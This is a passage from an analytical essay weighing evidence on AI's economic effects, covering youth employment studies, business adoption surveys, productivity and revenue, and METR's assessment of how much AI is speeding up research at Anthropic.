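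Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates, similar amounts of remote work or similar shares of graduates. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
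|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Education | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. But the measure of which jobs suffer from higher rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Remote work also explains little in these records, since the gap appears even in jobs that people can't do from home. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and the Stanford team thinks the different data explain the disagreement.

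Education is the more serious problem. Adjusting for it reduces the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is clearly different from zero. If AI hurts young graduates because it can reproduce what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. If something else hurt them, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and most of the gap isn't due to AI. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is correct, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

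Some of the decline also began too early for AI to have caused it. Young employment in exposed jobs boomed relative to other jobs during the pandemic and had started to fall back by late 2020. It has lost roughly 30 points since its peak. The first 13 reversed the boom, and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces the decline in recent graduates' employment advantage to the 2010s, and notes that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the Stanford economists have since conceded that AI's effects may have begun as late as 2024.

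The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. It concludes that AI probably isn't behind the weak labour market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but it counts less against the payroll study, because jobs exposed to AI could have had additional losses during a general slump.

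The size of the gap is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, growth in the most exposed fifth fell 13.2 points behind in the ADP records but only 2.2 points behind in a large government survey, where the interval included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

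### Danish workplaces and the youngest workers

Employment of early-career workers has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development and customer support, so the two studies' findings largely overlap. However, the American study lacked data on which firms used AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not.

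They found that the early-career share of employment changed equally at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, and ruled out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest effect consistent with the data would have lowered the overall share by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8%. On this calculation, chatbots explain at most a quarter of the decline.

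The calculation assumes that AI reduces hiring only where employers encourage its use. But many workers elsewhere used chatbots anyway, and a manager who expects AI to replace juniors may stop hiring them before her firm has bought any AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause. The decline would then result from employers' beliefs about AI and would be weak evidence of what AI can do. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. But the later date of the American data can't fully explain why the results differ, because the ADP records already showed a large gap in 2024.

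American comparisons of employment by AI use give conflicting results. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell most in the states that use Claude most. But NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms in which entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI. Both comparisons have a selection effect. States that use Claude heavily probably have more technology companies, which were cutting back after the pandemic, and firms that can afford a lot of AI are often growing already.

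### Effects that would count against either view

Neither view predicted higher pay for chatbot users by the end of 2024, and the Danish study would have missed most plausible effects on pay, so its pay result barely favors either view (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The study also came too early to test a more dramatic forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

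The American gap fits *AI 2027* somewhat better, because that scenario described turmoil for junior software engineers. The strength of this evidence depends on whether AI caused the gap. Suppose other causes had a 30% chance of producing a gap this large, and AI had a 40% chance of producing one if the fast view is right and a 20% chance if the slow view is right. If these causes are independent, the gap had a 58% chance under the fast view and a 44% chance under the slow one, a ratio of about 1.3. If researchers showed that the other causes could not have produced the gap, the ratio would rise to 2. Even that ratio would be modest, because ordinary technologies have also put particular groups out of work.

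Experienced workers would provide a better test. Suppose that by the end of 2028, total hours worked by people over 30 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 10% behind hours in other occupations, with a larger fall at firms that used more AI. Judging by their joint essay, both camps would be surprised, but this result might be three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow view, because it would mean people had lost work faster than new tasks appeared. Employment in the most exposed fifth, across all ages, is now only about 2% behind the average.

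Pay is a poor test of the two views even in the long run. It may rise if AI takes over the simple parts of a job, because the remaining work needs more skill, and may fall if AI takes over the difficult parts. Average pay could stay stable even if both were happening. Pay data would count against the slow-diffusion view only if pay in exposed jobs changed sharply within two or three years, say by 10% relative to similar jobs, and the change appeared first at firms that had adopted AI.

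A lack of job losses is at most weak evidence against the fast view so far, because the median dates its leading supporters give for strong AGI are still years away. It would start to be strong evidence if AI had taken over most AI research and, three or four years later, employers still hired and paid experienced accountants and programmers much as they do now.

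## How far firms have adopted AI and what they report from it

Payroll records show little effect of AI on pay or total employment so far, perhaps because most firms still use little of it. Researchers have also surveyed firms directly about whether they use AI and what they have gained from it. The answers vary widely depending on whom they ask and how they count. In late 2025, reported AI adoption in the United States ranged from 18% to 78%.

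### The Census question and its three wordings

The main official source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), the Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions about once every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms replied in each two-week round.

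From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% over two years. The American policy group EIG points out that this wording leaves out uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. Adoption had been growing by about four percentage points a year, so nearly all of that jump must come from the new wording, and a graph joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

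The change was controversial inside the Bureau. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes an unnamed Census economist who opposed it because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, supported the change.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* republishes each new Census Bureau figure. Under the broader wording of the question, the share of firms using AI reached 21.5% in early July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The Bureau then changed the question again. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. The small initial fall may mean nothing, since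 the figure had dropped by 1.4 points between two surveys the previous winter.

Short-term changes like these have misled people before. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show large companies using AI less, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business adoption had stalled. But Willison calculates that adoption under the broader wording rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October among firms with at least 250 employees.

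### Firms, workers and executives

Allen compares the Census figures with those from two other surveys. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers whether they use generative AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks executives whether their firms use AI. The table also includes an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

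| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census) | December 2025 | 18% |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Firms that use language models, weighted by employment (executives) | November 2025 | 54% |
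| Firms that use any AI, weighted by employment (executives) | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting matters because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers. If 17% of these firms and 37% of larger ones use AI, the share of firms using AI is 0.95 × 17 + 0.05 × 37, or 18%, and the share of workers employed at those firms is 0.27 × 17 + 0.73 × 37, or about 32%. These assumed rates reproduce both Census figures, and they are realistic. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI.

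Weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure of 18% and the executive figure of 78%, although Allen thinks firm size explains a considerable part of the gap. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions and the people answering them. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, so a factory with robots could count as using AI. Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, and about a tenth say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

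The worker survey counts anyone who has used a chatbot for work, even if the employer doesn't know about it. The executive survey counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, even if only a few people there use it. Allen therefore treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

Other high figures come from unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in Ramp's spending data paid for AI in September 2026. The data miss free tools and AI built into other software, so the share of these firms using AI must be even higher. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 surveyed graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. A selection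 effect is likely here too. In the Census data, only 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI at about the same time.

Supporters of the fast-transformation view can therefore cite 78% and supporters of the slow-diffusion view can cite 12% for the same month. Neither figure measures the share of working hours in which people use AI, which matters more for the economy.

### An S-curve from the Census figures

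New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the odds of using the technology grow by a constant percentage each year. If p is the share of firms using AI and t is time in years,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + r × t

Here a sets the starting level and r is the growth rate. Under the broader Census wording, p rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in 0.88 years, so r is ln(0.326 ÷ 0.209) ÷ 0.88, or about 0.50. Half of firms would use AI when the odds reach 1. At this rate, that would take ln(1 ÷ 0.326) ÷ 0.50, or about 2.2 years from October 2026. Reaching 90% of firms, where the odds are 9, would take about 6.6 years.

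The dates move a good deal when the calculation uses other stretches of the same series.

| Surveys used | Half of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to July 2026 | August 2029 | December 2034 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | December 2028 | May 2033 |
| February to October 2026 | June 2028 | October 2031 |

Two points can't show that adoption follows this curve, so this is arithmetic rather than a forecast. The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever will, a curve through the same two points reaches half of firms at the end of 2029 and never reaches 90%. The older series gives some support to a steady rate, since its rise from 3.7% to 10% implies an r of about 0.53. Growth in percentage points also sped up, as expected early in an S-curve. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, finds that the trend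 steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, although he used the data to choose the date of the change.

Even an accurate adoption curve would do little to show which view is right. If 90% of firms used AI in 2033, for example, that could fit both views. The curve shows when firms first use AI for anything, but on the slow view the longest delay comes later, when firms reorganize around it. On the fast view, AI research could be automated while most restaurants and builders still use no AI.

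### What executives say AI has done

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their own firms. Central banks helped run most of the surveys, which took place between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British surveys, executives are not paid to take part and staff verify their identities, which guards against the impostors common in paid online surveys.

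On average, 69% of firms used AI, and the executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week. But 89% said it had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. Productivity here means sales volume per employee, which is closer to the value of output than to time per task.

Yotzov and colleagues averaged the answers by counting "no impact" as 0%, a change of less than 5% as 2.5%, and any larger change as 7.5%. The average productivity gain was 0.29% over three years. For the next three years, executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%.

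The executives could have missed a small real gain. In a parallel survey, American employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If they got 25% more done in those hours, total output would rise by about 1.1%, even if all the extra work reached customers. Few executives could distinguish a gain that small from ordinary changes in sales.

The scoring also limits how well the survey can capture expectations of radical change. About 12% of executives expected a productivity gain of more than 5%. If all of them expected 50%, the true average forecast would be about 6.5%, not the reported 1.4%. Yotzov and colleagues show that their panels predict sales and employment a year ahead quite well, but those predictions were made in years without the kind of technology the fast view describes.

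A survey of American finance executives gives a larger estimate. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* puts the average gain in labour productivity from AI at 1.8% in 2025, with 3.0% expected for 2026. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, find that executives perceive larger gains than can be measured. This resembles the case of the programmers who thought AI had made them faster, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on either survey's average. Both surveys found effects of at most a few percent. Both camps would have thought effects of that size likely for 2023 to 2025, so the results barely favour either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

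### McKinsey's survey

The consulting firm McKinsey reports much wider use of AI but a similar lack of effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. In organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

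Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same as in 2025. The share that credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%, so there is no sign that firms that already gained a little now gain a lot. But 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity.

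McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and Dan Tinkoff is a global leader of QuantumBlack, its AI business, so the firm has an interest in reporting that AI is spreading and that its clients' competitors are moving ahead. It has less reason to invent flat earnings, although it can also sell help with closing a gap between individual gains and company profits. Tinkoff and colleagues recommend redesigning workflows because nearly three quarters of the most successful organizations had done so, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group had only 92 respondents, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

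In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting a reduction in the next year has nevertheless risen to 39%. The same pattern appeared among people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part doesn't explain it. Executives' expectations are therefore weak evidence that AI is about to have large effects.

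Flat earnings alongside growing use of AI agents fit the slow-diffusion view slightly better than the fast-transformation view. If the probability of seeing both were 60% under the slow view and 45% under the fast one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.3, which is too small to count as meaningful evidence.

### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of either view can explain small gains with the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms reorganize first and gain later, a pattern Humlum and Vestergaard suggested for Denmark. Statisticians count the hours a firm spends reorganizing but mostly miss the value of this work, because the firm doesn't sell it. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the investment and rises too steeply once the investment produces gains.

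Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It moves 10 workers from production to reorganizing the work around AI for a year, and the reorganization is worth as much as the 10 units they would have made.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Units made | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Value of reorganization, in units | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
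| Output per worker, counting reorganization | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Productivity held steady and then rose 20%, although measured output fell 10% and then rose 33%.

Productivity would also be low if the technology were not much use. If supporters explain every disappointing year by saying that the gains are still coming, no productivity figure can count against their claim. Low productivity then can't serve as evidence, though both views can still be tested on their other predictions. On the fast view, the upturn could come soon and be steep, while on the slow view reorganization could take decades.

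Researchers can test the J-curve by looking for the investment as well as the gains. A deep dip requires a lot of spending or staff time, and so far the spending looks small. In the Richmond Fed data, the average firm expected to invest $8.3 million in AI in 2026, about 0.24% of its $3.5 billion in revenue. The median firm expected to invest only $35,000. Unless firms are also devoting many unrecorded hours to reorganization, this is too little to hide a large gain. In the four-country survey, the few executives who reported any effect on productivity mostly reported a rise rather than a dip.

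If the J-curve explains the missing gains, the firms that reorganized earliest should recover first. Researchers could test this by identifying firms that redesigned their work in 2024 and predicting that their output per worker will pull ahead of that of similar firms by 2028. If it did not, the J-curve would be a poor explanation. An account of the finance executives' survey published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, calls adoption "broad but shallow", which suggests that few firms have yet reorganized enough for such a test.

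### Revenue as an indicator

People who hold the fast view often look at AI companies' revenue, which has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. Revenue is firmer evidence of demand than survey answers, because a firm that renews an expensive subscription presumably expects to benefit from it. Revenue also helps pay for the computing power AI research needs, so it affects whether the feedback loop in AI research can continue.

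Rapid revenue growth is compatible with slow adoption because

revenue from firms = number of paying firms × average spending per firm

The Census share of firms using AI grew by a factor of 1.42 between November 2025 and October 2026. If AI providers' revenue from firms had tripled over that period and the number of paying firms had grown in line with the Census share, spending per paying firm would have risen by a factor of 2.1. A few software companies running many coding agents could account for much of that increase. Michael Chui of McKinsey says that companies' use of tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

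Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. Revenue can also grow at the expense of other companies. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with AI coding tools. An AI company's sales then rise while a software company's fall, and the economy gains only the difference in cost or quality.

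Around the start of 2026, Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year and the revenue needed to justify the planned investment at about $650 billion a year. Revenue has grown since then. Starting from $50 billion, it would reach $650 billion in 3.7 years if it doubled every year and in 2.3 years if it tripled.

Revenue of $650 billion by 2029 might be twice as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, if most of it came from customers outside software whose own output was rising. If nearly all of it came from programmers and other AI companies, the ratio would be closer to 1. A long stall in revenue would count against the fast view, because AI companies would then struggle to pay for the research its forecast depends on.

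## How much AI speeds up research inside an AI company

The fast-transformation view depends on AI speeding up the development of better AI, which ordinary workplace trials do not measure. A trial with support agents or programmers can show that a tool is useful, but not that it will make the next model arrive sooner. Testing that requires measuring how quickly an AI company improves its models and estimating how quickly it would have improved them without AI.

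METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

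METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the speedup would help other companies speed up too. Even the full evidence would not have settled the question, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

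According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it would also bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, so it isn't clear which result would have been better for Anthropic.

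### Benchmark scores since October 2025

The main evidence that METR could publish is faster growth in the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate depends a good deal on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. From the released models alone, one could still argue that the old trend continued apart from a single jump at Mythos, a model from the spring. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders can't check their scores.

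Press accounts give several ranges for the result because METR produced several. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty in the main analysis. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's overall judgment is a factor of about 2, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgment by a team whose members partly disagreed, though some commentators call it a confidence interval.

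Anthropic's own estimates have been lower. Its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more for Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the estimates differ because its own included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the most specific objection to the benchmark evidence. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. As an invented example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year, 5 of them from the larger run, the remaining 14 points would be 1.4 times the old pace, which is also Ord's figure. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers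 that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part of its analysis that Anthropic did not redact. This may be true, but readers can't weigh the redacted evidence.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the acceleration could come from using ideas that others had already found, which is usually easier than finding new ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but found it convincing.

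| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across its analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

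METR also warns that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI tends to improve fastest. But the estimate could also be too low, because METR has seen the index grow more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Rodriguez points to mathematics, where improvement in benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to help with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

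### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A new kind of model can evidently speed up AI progress for a while, whether or not AI helped to invent it. In April 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute whose index Anthropic adapted, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

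METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past and try to rule out other causes, because nobody had randomly assigned AI to some of the company's research teams and withheld it from others.

The obvious alternative explanation is more computing power. Benchmark indices tend to rise by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, so a company that tripled its compute every year would improve at about the same pace each year. To double that pace through compute alone, it would have to multiply its compute by nine every year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the result.

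Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics are not satisfied by this because Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's statement covers compute for training, but a company also needs compute for experiments and for the AI agents that assist its staff. If Anthropic greatly increased that spending, some of the effect that METR attributes to AI is also due to the increase, and might fade once the spending stopped growing.

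METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR reasoned that extra staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. One staff member said that colleagues had found promising directions only because they could hand Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But METR thinks other causes probably also played a large part in late 2025, so AI shouldn't be credited with the whole change of pace.

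If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in research pace, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7 rather than 2. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7.

### Staff who feel twelve times as fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Mythos 5.

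METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and one person's gain does not necessarily carry over to the company. Even if the answers were right, making an employee 12 times as fast at 55% of her work would only double her output if AI did nothing for the rest. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

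Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal fourfold gain would mean. The company would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely for Mythos, and says he would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed in it.

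Records of code avoid faulty impressions but have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic models this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if a researcher spent a third of her time coding before AI and still does, and other work can partly make up for less code, her output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2.

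Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Developers in the GitHub records wrote many times more code but published only slightly more finished software, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. Progress also depends on experiments and computing power, not just on researchers' output.

### Claude's share of the research

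Anthropic also measures how much of its research work Claude does with little help. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, with human supervision. None of the work had reached the highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolates this series and finds that AI would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation calls for the same caution as an adoption curve drawn through a few points. The first quarter of the work may also have been the easiest to hand over to AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

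Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The company's safety policy has an earlier threshold, which it calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
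- The acceleration could plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, just below that threshold. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the latest version of the filing says the company has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, had already reached the same conclusion from METR's report.

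The line is a policy trigger, and the research doesn't change abruptly between 1.97 and 2. But Anthropic's admission is some evidence, since the company has seen the data it redacted. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says AI is speeding up the research, though it's hard to say exactly how much.

### The schedule in AI 2027

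Rodriguez says that the speedup METR found does not happen in *AI 2027* until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. But the two figures measure different things. METR compared the overall pace of progress with the past. The scenario's figure of 50% for early 2026 compares progress in algorithms with what it would have been without AI, and leaves out progress from adding compute.

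For a rough conversion, suppose also that half of the old progress came from growing compute, and that compute still contributes the same amount. With the old pace set at 1, compute and algorithms each contributed 0.5. At a pace of 2, algorithms contribute 1.5. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, or 0.8, algorithms would have contributed 0.7 without it, so AI multiplies algorithmic progress by 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates, always attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

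| Overall pace relative to the past | AI's effect on overall pace | AI's effect on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

METR's central estimate puts Anthropic well past the scenario's early 2026 figure by October, while Ord's estimate has it only just reaching that figure by then, more than half a year late. METR's data don't rule out either estimate.

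Progress slightly behind the scenario would still be faster than its authors expected, because they presented it as a fairly fast case and have since moved their forecasts later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. He says METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive within one to two years.

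### Whether one doubling leads to the next

For the fast view to hold, faster research must produce models that speed up research further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR summarized in July 2026, models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

A simple calculation shows why knowing the current pace isn't enough to answer that question. If each step of progress equals what Anthropic achieved in two years at its old pace, a step takes 12 months at twice that pace. The table shows three invented ways the pace could change from one step to the next.

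| Step | Pace doubles each time | Pace rises by 1 each time | Each rise is half the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 12 months | 2, 12 months | 2, 12 months |
| 2 | 4, 6 months | 3, 8 months | 2.5, 9.6 months |
| 3 | 8, 3 months | 4, 6 months | 2.75, 8.7 months |
| 4 | 16, 1.5 months | 5, 4.8 months | 2.875, 8.3 months |

If the pace keeps doubling, the steps get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into two years. No real process could keep doubling forever, but AI could become enormously more capable before the doubling stopped. If the pace rises by a fixed amount with each step, progress keeps accelerating, but an unlimited number of steps would not fit into any finite time. If each rise is half the one before, the pace never exceeds three times the original. All three cases start with the same first year, and METR's assessment covers only that year.

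Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Even if there is no bottleneck, the pace may not double again, since progress also continues in the slowest case above.

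### The slow-diffusion reply

Before METR's report came out, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of Claude's share of research by distinguishing several things that readers of the chart tend to confuse. People can delegate a task to AI and still supervise it. A company can automate every task it can specify and still need people for the process as a whole. Automating the process may not speed up progress, let alone create a self-improving system.

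His main precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it's unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same when AI can do every research task that people can define. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but essential, so they would remain the bottleneck. He thinks this is desirable because it keeps people in control.

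He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere consult similar models and end up with similar ideas. He argues that true progress can be recognized only in retrospect, so a company may optimize for output that is easy to count.

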